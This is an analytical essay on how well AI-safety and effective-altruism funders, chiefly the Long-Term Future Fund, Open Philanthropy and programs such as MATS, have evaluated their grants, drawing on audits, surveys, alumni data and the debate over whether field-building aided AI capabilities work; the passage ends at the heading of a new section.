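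Comparing whole organizations is harder still. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) explored whether numerical estimates would help, but didn't arrive at figures that could be used to rank the groups. To do that, he would have had to resolve the remaining uncertainties about each group and convert all their work, from mathematics to policy, into a common unit. He warned readers not to base real decisions on his results and reported significant mistakes in two of his earlier evaluations.

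A test fixed in advance can show whether a group achieved its goals, but it can't address Shlegeris's objection, which is about what the same people would have done without the grant. The best time to ask them is before they know whether they will be funded. A funder could ask all applicants what they would do if rejected, then check how many of the rejected applicants followed that plan.

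## Audits of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants

People discuss the grants to OpenAI and MIRI because something notable came of them. Checking every grant in a round avoids this selection bias, and the Long-Term Future Fund is a good candidate for such a check. The fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million before it closed in August 2026, according to EA Funds, which ran it. For a few years, its managers publicly explained many of these grants.

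### Sempere's audit

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere evaluated 23 grants worth $803,650 from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He left out five others, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He looked up the results in 2021, when the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

He aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He searched Google and two forums popular with people in AI safety and effective altruism, contacted few people, and then put each grant in one of five categories.

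| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

When a reader asked whose expectations these were, he explained that he had judged each grant, without seeing its application, by whether it achieved the purpose given in the fund's published reasoning, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

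Sempere published his evaluations of only two grants. One was $39,000 for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views when the fund made the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view (his figures work out at about 8), which he considered very cheap. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the fund could claim only part of the credit. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but said the important question was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some broader change in society.

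The other grant was $50,000 for Vyacheslav Matyuhin to run Kocherga, a community center in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Matyuhin told Sempere that the grant had kept the center alive until 2020, when it became financially independent. It then moved online and held 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere had difficulty checking this because the center's website is in Russian, so his rating of "as successful as expected" depends largely on Matyuhin's own account.

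Sempere kept the other 21 of his 23 evaluations private. He thought grantees might find them unfair or stressful, and that most of those who failed had probably taken risks worth taking. His judgments were also speculative, and a public mistake could badly hurt the person it was about. These are good reasons for privacy, but outsiders cannot check those 21 ratings. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and some of them found it at least somewhat useful.

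### What share of the grants met expectations?

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. This counts the six grants with very little information as failures, which is probably too harsh. When Sempere followed up on some of the grants he had found little about, he learned that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Other ways of counting give very different results.

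| Assumption | Share of grants that met expectations | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| The six unknowns all failed | 48% (11 of 23) | 41% |
| Ignore the unknowns | 65% (11 of 17) | 63% |
| The unknowns all succeeded | 74% (17 of 23) | 76% |
| The unknowns and the five excluded grants all failed | 39% (11 of 28) | 33% |
| The unknowns and the five excluded grants all succeeded | 79% (22 of 28) | 81% |

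Sempere summarized the results as "a 30 to 40% success rate" but didn't say how he got that range. He may have been thinking of the money, since 41% of it went to grants that met expectations. He may have counted the five excluded grants as failures, which gives a success rate of 39% by number of grants and 33% by money. Or he may have counted only the grants that beat expectations, which were six of the 17 with known results (35%). His range and the 74% in the table probably measure different things.

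Some of the ratings are also wrong. Sempere later estimated that the audit contained two significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones, out of 24 grants (one more than in his table). His estimate can only include the mistakes he knew about. If each significant mistake caused a grant to be wrongly counted in the 48% or wrongly left out, the correct figure could be anywhere from 39% to 57%.

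These figures don't measure the hit rate, meaning the share of grants that become huge successes. Suppose a funder makes ten grants, each with a 10% chance of a huge success, and nine of them achieve nothing. A believer in hits-based giving would expect this result, but an auditor who asks whether each project achieved its purpose would record nine failures. A funder that paid only for conferences could score close to 100% without a hit, because conferences nearly always take place. In Sempere's audit, grants for conferences and workshops generally achieved their purpose.

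The categories also don't measure how much good each grant did. One reader pointed out that a single grant could have produced 99% of the total impact, even if that grant had fallen short of expectations. Another wanted an extra category for grants that did far better than expected, because finding even one might matter more than everything else in the table. Sempere agreed that ignoring total value was one of the weakest parts of his audit.

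People drew opposite conclusions from the same table. Sempere found the success rate intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Another reader's first reaction was that the results were so positive that the fund couldn't be taking enough risk. A third thought they showed good calibration, because six grants had beaten expectations and six had fallen short. But the fund hadn't given Sempere probabilities to check, so he had to infer its expectations from its write-ups after seeing the results, which is the situation in which Fischhoff's students made their errors.

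Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do performed significantly better. A funder could therefore wait for people to prove themselves through unpaid work before supporting them, though this would exclude anyone who can't afford to work for free. He also thought that researchers with well-defined plans had done better, but he was less sure of this because hindsight may have led him to rate plans as less well-defined when they hadn't worked.

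### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022 the fund gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, a critic searched for the game and found no trace of it. The company's only release was a city-building game from 2020, which it had since stopped developing.

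The fund manager who had evaluated the application replied that the grant was bad in retrospect because the developer didn't seem to have done very much with it, though a game might still come out. Nobody else in the long discussion that followed could point to a released game either.

The manager also said that the fund probably wouldn't make such a grant today, partly because of the missing game and partly because money had become scarcer. Neither reason shows whether the grant was a reasonable bet at the time. The missing game is known only in hindsight, and the funding bar was low in mid-2022, when the FTX Future Fund was still giving and good projects were hard to find.

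The manager argued that it was, because most early-stage projects of this kind fail and $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a competent software engineer's time at market rates. A skeptic answered that the critic had raised two separate problems. A game's popularity is hard to predict, but whether the game will exist at all "shouldn't be a big roll of the dice". The skeptic added that if several grantees produced nothing, this would suggest that the fund was bad at vetting applicants, and hits-based giving wouldn't excuse it.

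A funder can reduce that risk by paying in stages, which the fund had done with other grants but not this one. Another manager thought staged payments might have been good here, but that agreeing on conditions can easily double the time needed to evaluate an application. This manager believed the developer had put in the promised hours, so saw no reason to ask for the money back.

Even if the game had come out and been popular, the fund's managers might not have agreed on its value. They disagreed about a game on a similar theme, in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. It had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One manager knew of nobody who had taken up AI safety work because of it and estimated its traceable long-term impact at about zero. The manager who had evaluated the Lone Pine grant knew several people who had found ideas about AI safety through the game, and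 guessed it was worth more than $100,000.

The critic claimed to have found numerous other cases, "many even worse", including independent researchers who had published no papers, but didn't list these cases. Lone Pine Games was a company, so naming it was kinder than naming an individual. Its grant was also unusual, because it was about three times the size of the fund's median grant at the time, and a manager said the fund did relatively little advocacy of this kind. One failure chosen by a critic can show that the fund made a grant with poor safeguards, but not how often it did so.

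A manager asked the critic for the other cases, to compare them with the fund's internal progress reports, and agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations of its past grants. The fund had commissioned some work of this kind but was "unhappy with the results", and the manager thought finding a better approach should be a priority for the second half of 2024. It would be useful to know why the fund was unhappy, since an evaluation can disappoint a funder by being shallow or unflattering.

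### What the fund knew and what it published

In 2019 someone asked one of the fund's managers whether there was a plan to follow up on grants. The manager wanted to but thought the fund didn't have the time. For the moment, the manager planned to look closely at grantees' results when they applied for more money, because many would probably reapply and the decision whether to fund them again would depend on those results.

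Renewals give the fund a chance to learn about individual grantees. Alexander Turner, an AI alignment researcher, received a series of grants from the fund between 2019 and 2023. In the fund's report for January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), Oliver Habryka explains that he disagreed quite strongly with most of Turner's choices of research direction. But Habryka, who had recommended the grants himself, ranked them among the fund's best in recent years, because Turner had produced more insight than he expected and had shown that Habryka was at least partly wrong.

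Following up on reapplicants is also an unreliable way to assess the whole fund. People who gave up on their projects are unlikely to reapply, and so are people who did so well that a university or a bigger funder took them on. A manager who looks mainly at renewals could therefore miss many of the best and worst results.

Managers sometimes also added later thoughts to their public write-ups. Linchuan Zhang felt shaky about recommending $200,000 for the three founders of Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, but soon came to feel "really good" about it. By June 2023 Zhang was more confused about the grant's value, although the team was doing at least moderately well by the standards of the original case for the grant. Zhang's view had changed mostly for reasons unrelated to the team. Startup valuations had fallen and donors had less money, so $200,000 seemed a higher price.

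By 2024 the fund was collecting progress reports from grantees every six months. These gave its managers much better information than Sempere could find with a search engine, but the managers used it mainly to decide whether to give the same people more grants.

The public record was becoming less complete at the same time. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *Long-Term Future Fund* that two of the 34 grantees from the second half of 2021 asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. From January 2022 to April 2023, according to Bergal and colleagues, the fund made 327 grants, and 52 grantees made the same request. Those 52 received $1.41 million, or 12% of the money paid out.

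Some grantees who asked for privacy may have had good reasons, such as working on sensitive policy questions, but the grants missing from the public list are unlikely to be typical. In 2024 a manager said it was "very unfortunate" that the fund's notable advocacy grants were private, though they came to very little money. If those grants succeeded, the public list makes the fund look less effective than it was. The list would instead overstate the fund's effectiveness if people with weak projects were more likely to ask for privacy.

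To describe its decisions without identifying anyone, the Long-Term Future Fund also published *The grant decision boundary*, a list of fictionalized grants based on applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected. The list shows donors what an extra dollar might pay for, but it doesn't help auditors, because they can't look up what happened to a fictional grant.

### Outside reviews

Donors had wanted an independent check for some time. In *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, one person wrote that they had given nothing to longtermist causes, partly because funds like this one seemed to be saying "just trust us". A guest manager at the fund replied that they would love to pay for such an evaluator if someone could do the job well. After Sempere's audit, people at EA Funds discussed paying $2,000 for any outside evaluation that forum readers rated highly, whatever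 it found. They worried that a paid evaluator might say what the fund wanted to hear, or appear to.

The first outside review of the fund as an organization came from Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the group recommended the fund as "top-rated" and planned to send it half the budget of the group's own new fund for reducing catastrophic risks. It gave three main reasons, none of which was a measured result of the fund's past grants: the fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, it could use a lot more money, and donors had no clearly better option.

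The reviewers also found that the fund was slow to answer applicants and needed to improve the "quantity, diversity, and quality" of the reasons it recorded for its grants. They attributed both problems to a rapid rise in applications. The poor record of reasons is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to judge the grants later.

Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, compared the Long-Term Future Fund with a similar fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which makes fewer, larger grants. He thought the Long-Term Future Fund had more room to improve its processes, but didn't take this to mean that its grants were worse. He found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund for a donor's next dollar, so Giving What We Can recommended both.

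These reviews were short, and the reviewers weren't fully independent. Giving What We Can spent an average of about ten working days on each organization it reviewed, including planning. It belonged to the same legal entity as EA Funds and had helped start the Longview fund. Townsend disclosed the ties to Longview's fund and acknowledged that his team lacked deep expertise in the subject. He also noted that experts often disagree about whether a grant in this field does good or harm. The reviews are better evidence than the fund's description of itself, but they mainly show that a brief inspection found no reason to stop donating.

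Giving What We Can listed re-evaluating the Long-Term Future Fund among its next priorities in *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, but the fund closed first. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), the group approached eight possible subjects for evaluation in 2026 and found only one available and ready, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. The 2023 review is therefore the group's last evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund.

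### Can the rounds be compared over time?

Repeating Sempere's audit on a later round would be almost useless for judging whether the fund had improved, because some grants' results would be unknown. Suppose an auditor again found very little information on 26% of the grants, and all the others had met expectations. The later round's success rate would then be between 74% and 100%. The earlier rate could have been as high as 74%, so even this record wouldn't prove that the fund had improved.

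Private grants make the fund harder to audit. If each of the 52 unreported grantees received one grant, 16% of the grants from January 2022 to April 2023 are missing from the public record. If an auditor found very little on 26% of the rest, the results of 38% of all grants would be unknown. Even if all the other grants succeeded, the auditor could conclude only that at least 62% of the total had.

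There are also too few early grants for a reliable comparison with later rounds. Even if we ignore the unknowns, 11 successes out of 17 (65%) are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 41% to 83%. If 80% of grants in a later round met expectations, the apparent improvement could easily be luck.

The meaning of "as expected" also changes with the fund's bar for making grants. When the bar is higher, the fund expects more of each grant, so the same percentage of grants meeting expectations would represent better results. The bar can change with the amount of money available. In early 2019, according to the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after applications for the April round had closed, and the managers reopened applications for two weeks before choosing the grants. The donation equaled more than 70% of the value of all 28 grants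 in the two rounds that Sempere looked at. In late 2022, the fund raised its bar because it had less money. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the fund's earlier grants from that year, assuming that its managers' ratings were consistent.

Applications rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, which gave the managers more people to choose from. The managers also changed. In 2023 EA Funds announced that the fund's chair, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, would step down to make the two organizations more separate. Habryka stayed involved from the 2019 round until the end, so some of the same judgment went into both early and late grants. Checking whether that judgment improved would require comparing the grants each manager recommended, but the public reports identify the manager for only some of them.

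EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* takes a similar view of the fund's record. It says a new team should not inherit the old name because the record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". The fund's managers gave several reasons for closing it, including better uses of their time, the arrival of other funders and the legal difficulty of unusual grants, but they did not cite an evaluation of their past grants.

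The best material for an audit is probably still in the fund's files, which include the applications, the managers' ratings and the six-monthly progress reports. An auditor could use these to judge grants from several years by one standard. Like Sempere, the auditor could publish totals without naming anyone, and so could include the private grants. One commenter in 2024 suggested spending 2% of a fund's grant money on outside evaluation. That would be about $700,000 for this fund's whole history, but an audit of a few hundred randomly chosen grants might cost much less.

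EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a new full-time team. EA Funds promises quarterly reports that assess the impact of its grants and include private grants in the totals. The first is due before the end of 2026. The new fund has also agreed to an evaluation by Giving What We Can in early 2027. Its oldest grants will be only a few months old by then, whereas Sempere evaluated grants that were at least two years old, so a comparison on equal terms won't be possible until late 2028.

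## Surveys and career records as evidence on field-building

Field-building grants are meant to bring people into the field, and their careers are easier to track than reductions in risk. Open Philanthropy surveyed several hundred such people in 2020 and 2023 about what had influenced their careers, and some of the training programs it supports have tracked their alumni. These results helped persuade the funder to spend far more on field-building. But almost nobody has checked what happened to similar people who didn't get the same help.

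### What the funder believed beforehand

Before Open Philanthropy had results of its own, it studied how earlier philanthropists had helped young fields grow, in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017). Muehlhauser chose cases partly because they resembled AI safety as he and his colleagues saw it in 2016, and partly because good sources existed. His main conclusion was that people had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as fellowships, conferences, professorships and student clubs, and that these methods often work.

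The case he studied most closely was bioethics. In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised ethical questions that most American doctors didn't want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took up these questions, and foundations paid for institutes where they could study them full-time. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required one.

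Muehlhauser thought the funders of bioethics had mostly done the obvious things and "got lucky" with how much came of it. A historian he quotes attributes the field's success to American doctors leaving a gap in authority over ethics. European medical societies kept that authority, and bioethicists there remained less influential. So even in this case, circumstances may have mattered as much as grants.

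He also found that advocates of cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology courted the public before they had done much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighboring fields. The resulting hostility may have held both fields back. The funders of the conservative legal movement did better because they criticized their own strategy and changed it. But most of his investigations were quick, and fields that never grew rarely leave good sources, so the cases can't show how often the obvious methods fail.

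### How the 2020 survey worked

In the autumn of 2020, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to describe how they had come to work, or consider working, on its longtermist priorities. About 90% (217) answered, a high response rate for a questionnaire that probably took three hours. Each respondent received $200 or could have it sent to a charity.

Open Philanthropy did not choose the people it surveyed at random. It asked advisers in areas such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable, preferably ones who had come to notice since mid-2017. As a guide, it suggested recommending someone if the adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep that person from being barred from the field. Some of the advisers worked at organizations that the survey asked about.

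Respondents first listed, without prompting, whatever had increased their positive impact on the world beyond what they would expect of people with similar abilities and backgrounds. They then picked the four most important items. This produced 867 answers, ranging from medical school to conversations with a particular person. Between 45% and 50% of the answers clearly related to effective altruism or neighboring communities.

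Next, respondents rated 34 listed organizations, authors, works and discussion groups. "Slightly helped" earned one point, "helped" three and "helped a lot" ten, with matching negative scores for anything that had hindered them. Respondents could give each of the two most extreme ratings at most three times.

A small group of staff and advisers then gave each respondent a weight for the expected value of their career, so that one person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with weights of 50 each. Most weights were under 100, but a few were much higher. Open Philanthropy stressed that these were guesses and kept them private.

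### Which influences came out on top

Some influences did well on every measure the funder used: 80,000 Hours (which gives career advice), the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose puts three others in a second tier because their scores depended more on the measure: OpenAI, the discussion site LessWrong, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Rose worked on the Open Philanthropy team that funds this kind of work.

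- Organizations got 60–70% of the credit that respondents gave to the 34 items on the list. Books, blogs and other content got 20–30%, and groups and discussion sites got 10–20%.
- University groups got 65–75% of the credit given to local groups of all kinds. Those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone got 40–55%.
- The best performers on the list earned about 40 times as many points as the worst. None earned more than 10% of the total.

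Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few efforts would have more than 100 times the impact of the rest, but the survey led it to doubt this. If impact is spread more evenly, that would be a problem for hits-based giving, which is based on the expectation that a few successes will dominate. But the survey's rating scale made 100-fold differences unlikely to appear. The highest positive rating was worth only ten times the lowest, so one influence could score 100 times higher than another only if it also reached many more people or more heavily weighted ones.

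The scores also aren't adjusted for cost. A student group that cost a few thousand dollars could earn the same number of points as an organization that cost millions, and a funder deciding what to fund next would want to know what each one cost.

### Why these results are hard to interpret

Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they answered without prompting. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore the high rank because respondents may have credited Open Philanthropy for funding other items on the list. Respondents also knew that a possible future funder could see who had given each answer.

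Individual respondents were sometimes inconsistent. In a sample of 50, about 20% named an organization, work or discussion group as one of the four biggest factors in their life, but later ranked a different one from the list higher. Rose suspected that when people were asked whether an organization had helped them, they sometimes answered based on whether they liked it.

A bigger problem is that the survey mostly recorded what Rose called "success stories". Suppose two student groups each have ten members who go on to work in AI safety and name the group as a top influence. Both groups would get the same score, even if nine of the first group's ten members would have entered the field anyway, while none of the second group's would have, but that group also put off 15 other students who might have joined.

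Respondents reported little harm, partly because people whom a group or workshop had driven away completely would not have been invited to take the survey. For all but a few of the influences, negative ratings made up less than 10% of the points. Respondents reacted negatively more often to influences associated with the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, although they said some of these also did a lot of good.

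The survey also measured results with a delay. On average, respondents had first heard of effective altruism or similar ideas in 2015, and Rose thought most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018. So a program that Open Philanthropy first funded in 2019 would barely have appeared in the responses.

### Zabel's 2022 review

Claire Zabel took over this area of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in early 2019 and published a review of it in 2022. Her team had committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, and had already committed more than $65 million for 2022. She had become more confident in its past grants, partly because enough promising people said the projects it funded had helped them significantly. Her description of this evidence fits the 2020 survey. If she meant that survey, much of her confidence came from what the grantees had done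 before she took over.

The confidence also came from a lower funding bar, because longtermist donors had much more money by then. Zabel concluded that grants like her earlier ones would probably be well above that bar, which can be true even if the earlier grants had done no better than anyone expected.

Zabel's team therefore spent less time evaluating opportunities and more time creating them, for example by setting up scholarships. This makes sense if another month of evaluation would rarely change a decision. But she also thought the best tenth of her team's funding did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. With a gap that large, finding out which grants were in each group could be very valuable if the best grantees could use more money. Evaluation would also become more useful if money ran short and the bar for funding rose again, which happened within months.

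Nearly all the mistakes Zabel admitted came from being too slow or too cautious. She thought she should have hired more people sooner and turned earlier from evaluating existing grants to creating new opportunities. She had probably asked grantees for too much information for too long, and she wished she had argued more forcefully for promising bets with little evidence behind them. She named no grant that she regretted making. Few people foresaw that a year later FTX would be bankrupt and money scarce, so it would be unfair to conclude from those events that she had drawn the wrong lessons.

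She also worried about the opposite problem of funding whatever produced impressive numbers, and about her own motivated reasoning. Many new field-building projects had started, and she said she would be "a lot more pessimistic about the value of much of our work" if the effective altruist and longtermist community didn't begin to grow faster again within a year or two.

### Did the community grow?

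AI safety has grown since November 2022, when FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT. MATS, the training program that began at Stanford, accepted 33% of its applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025, even though its cohorts had grown. Open Philanthropy's field-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, two and a half times what it committed in 2021.

But this isn't quite the growth Zabel said she was looking for. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, writes that before 2023 many more of the people doing useful work on AI safety had come to it through effective altruism, but newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. So the field could have grown quickly while effective altruism stagnated. Zabel didn't say how she would measure growth or how much would be enough, so both her supporters and her critics could claim to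 be right.

Neither result would be strong evidence about her grants. The damage FTX did to effective altruism's money and reputation would be an obvious explanation if the movement failed to grow in 2023, as would the sudden public interest in chatbots if AI safety grew. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives language models some of the credit for the field's growth but maintains that it wouldn't have grown nearly as much without active field-building. It cites as evidence a survey by Coefficient Giving, which funds 80,000 Hours, and 80,000 Hours did very well in that survey.

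Open Philanthropy ran that survey in 2023, asking 329 people similar questions. As before, each person could name up to four influences without prompting.

| Influence | Share of respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |

Sixty percent of respondents named at least one program or organization that the field-building team was funding. Bergal, who works on that team and was trying to recruit people to the area, warns that respondents knew who was asking. Some had also come to the survey through field-building organizations, which would raise the figure even if those organizations had made no difference. Only six people named MATS, now one of the best-known programs, because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. A program's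 success can therefore take a long time to show up in these surveys.

Bergal also collected detailed accounts, which she says she cherry-picked, from people whose work she admires. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety group Apollo Research, told her that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He also said his personal grants, including one from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022, removed his financial excuses for not trying. His account is stronger evidence than a vague statement that a program helped, because he names a specific result and explains how the money led to it, but nobody knows how many people received similar help and founded nothing.

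### Training programs and their missing comparison groups

Training programs have better records than funders do because they know exactly whom they taught. Of the 342 people who took one AI safety course, the organizers estimated that 18 were working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time by early 2024. The course may not account for all of this increase, because people who sign up for such a course usually want to enter the field already, and the number of jobs was rising.

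No AI safety talent program seems to have published a proper test of whether it works. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined what 17 of them had made public. Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator, was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs, though she offered to help design a study.

- None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group.
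- None had specified its measures of success before a cohort started.
- Two had published the response rate of the survey behind their claims.
- One had published its full cost per successful outcome.

The closest thing to a comparison group Thomas-Walters found in effective altruism was Fodor and Tidmarsh's 2024 study of regional conference attendees. Attending a conference is a much lighter intervention than a fellowship.

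AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018 and costs between $60,000 and $300,000 a year to run, was the only one of the 17 programs to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The assessors warned that the camp recruits people who are already interested in AI safety, so participants who seemed to advance because of the camp might have done so without it. Better-funded programs had often disclosed less. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, suspected that they had less reason to commission an assessment, and that the camp did so because it was struggling to raise money.

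Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had made several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never released them. If so, the funder may know much more than is public. Another participant in the discussion wished it would publish its analyses of all its grants over $10 million. ML4Good, another training program, responded quickly to the criticism by publishing its own impact assessment and said it would try to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

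Even an accurate count of alumni in AI safety jobs would overstate what a program had added. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field bigger only if the person wouldn't have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the job. Suppose 80% of alumni find jobs in the field, half of those would have done so without the program, and half of the remaining jobs would have gone to someone just as good. The program has then added 20 people per 100 alumni. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, while the field is mainly short of senior mentors, managers and grantmakers. An equally good candidate is therefore more likely to be available for a junior job.

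### What MATS knows about its alumni

MATS publishes more data on its alumni than most programs. In its 2024 alumni survey, 49% of respondents were working on alignment for an employer and 29% were doing so independently, 78% in total. But only 46% of alumni responded, so the share of all alumni working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were, to 90%, if all of them were.

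As evidence that MATS made a difference, Kidd pointed out that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Combining the two answers makes the result hard to use, because "possibly" might mean a 10% chance. Thomas-Walters noted that 30% of alumni would have joined the program without a stipend, and thought these determined people were the most likely to have entered the field without the program.

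MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025, and 123 replied. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact, since successful alumni are more likely to answer. When asked how the program had helped, 32 people mentioned research skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, while a stronger résumé may only help one candidate beat another, though it can also help employers find good people faster.

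A separate internal study by MATS (2026) comes closer to the main question of whether experience improves selection. It compared information about applicants with the ratings mentors later gave them, which is more specific feedback than most funders get. In three cohorts, a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. But people with poor test scores were less likely to be admitted, so nobody knows how many of them would have done well. The study recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight, and MATS had already begun to rely on it less.

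The same study found no visible improvement in the fellows. Their average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, even though MATS changed how it chose them. Not long before, a MATS staff member had written online that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had "consistently increased". Both could be true if the rise came in earlier cohorts. Fellows may also have improved while mentors came to expect more of them, in which case the ratings would not show the improvement.

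### A comparison someone could run

Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants just above and just below a program's cutoff, which works only if selection near the cutoff is close to chance. The evidence suggests that it is, since information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in MATS mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Thomas-Walters also cites a senior researcher's assessments of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who turned out strongest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

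For its summer 2026 program, MATS received about 2,200 applications, made about 120 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list. If 80% of those with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list were working full-time on AI safety 18 months later, a comparison of the two groups would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 80% and 70%, the chance would fall to about 31%, which is why Thomas-Walters wants several programs to pool their data. The groups also wouldn't be perfectly comparable, since those with offers were stronger applicants on average and some people on the waiting list may have joined MATS later or found another fellowship.

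Someone who works with ML4Good objected that this comparison would miss most of what matters, because the program is mainly for the best three people in a class of 15. Another commenter raised a similar concern, and Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to find AI safety jobs without a fellowship. Both points are reasonable, and the study would be more useful for deciding whether to add ten places than whether to run the program at all.

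Kidd had a different objection, to the idea of choosing at random among the best applicants for one round. He said MATS depends on mentors who volunteer their time and want to work with the strongest candidates, and its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long time if AI is advancing quickly. He also said the program's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety faster, not to recruit people who would never have come. A study could still look up what happened to past applicants without taking up any mentor's time, and it could measure speed fairly easily by recording how long each group took to find a first job.

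### Staff for the companies racing to build AI

The most serious charge against AI safety field-building is now that it supplies workers to the industry its members worry about. Muehlhauser's main takeaways in 2017 did not address this possibility. The charge covers far more than the people who joined OpenAI because of Open Philanthropy's grant. A commenter on Bergal's article argued that the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could all loosely be called results of field-building, and that if they count, field-building has "probably been strongly net negative to date".

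Open Philanthropy's surveys can't settle this, because they counted as a success what the critics consider the harm. In 2020, OpenAI scored much better in the weighted results than in the unweighted ones because its employees tended to get high weights and to say that OpenAI had increased their positive impact.

Career records are more informative, but their results depend on how people are counted. The *MATS alumni impact analysis* of 2024 found that 1.4% of alumni were working on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful). This was one person, compared with about 35 employed on alignment. The report names two other alumni working on capabilities who answered too late to be included in the statistics, and adding them changes the ratio to about one for every 12. A MATS staff member, using longer-term career data, has since put it at one for every eight in safety roles.

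MATS's main defense is that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so each additional safety researcher matters more. A supporter who cited *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* illustrated this with made-up figures of 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, so one more person would increase safety work by 0.1% or capabilities work by 0.01%. If AI progress is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers, and all that matters is how much safety work gets done before dangerous AI arrives, then one new safety researcher makes up for ten new capabilities researchers.

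If MATS's ratio of eight to one is right, each alumnus working on capabilities would have to speed up AI as much as 80 typical researchers for the program to do more harm than good. If only a quarter of the alumni in safety roles are real additions to the field, the figure drops to 20. Very few employees have that much influence, but the founder of a leading AI company might. Field-building's harms could be as heavy-tailed as its benefits, and a program could look safe for years before one alumnus did more harm than all the others did good.

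The calculation also assumes that everyone in a safety job makes AI safer. One commenter worried that research to make current models more reliable could speed up AI without solving the problems that more powerful systems will pose. On that view, some of the people MATS counts as successes should count against the program.

Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for the AI companies should also credit it for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks. She doubts that the world would have gained much time without that movement, and thinks it would have used the time less well. She also expects new programs to speed up AI less than the early ones may have, since the industry now attracts huge amounts of money and talent without them. This last point is the most convincing, but it only supports future grants.

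Oliver Habryka, the former Long-Term Future Fund manager, agreed that critics should count benefits as broadly as costs, but still found it "pretty plausible" that field-building had done net harm so far. He runs Lightcone, which 5% of respondents named as a top influence in 2023. In his view, field-building is predictably very good when it helps people understand what is happening, and predictably very bad when it mostly moves people into jobs where the incentives favor building more powerful AI. He offered to register predictions about which programs would fall into each group, once he and Bergal agreed on what counts as harm.

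## Forecasts that grantmakers wrote down and scored

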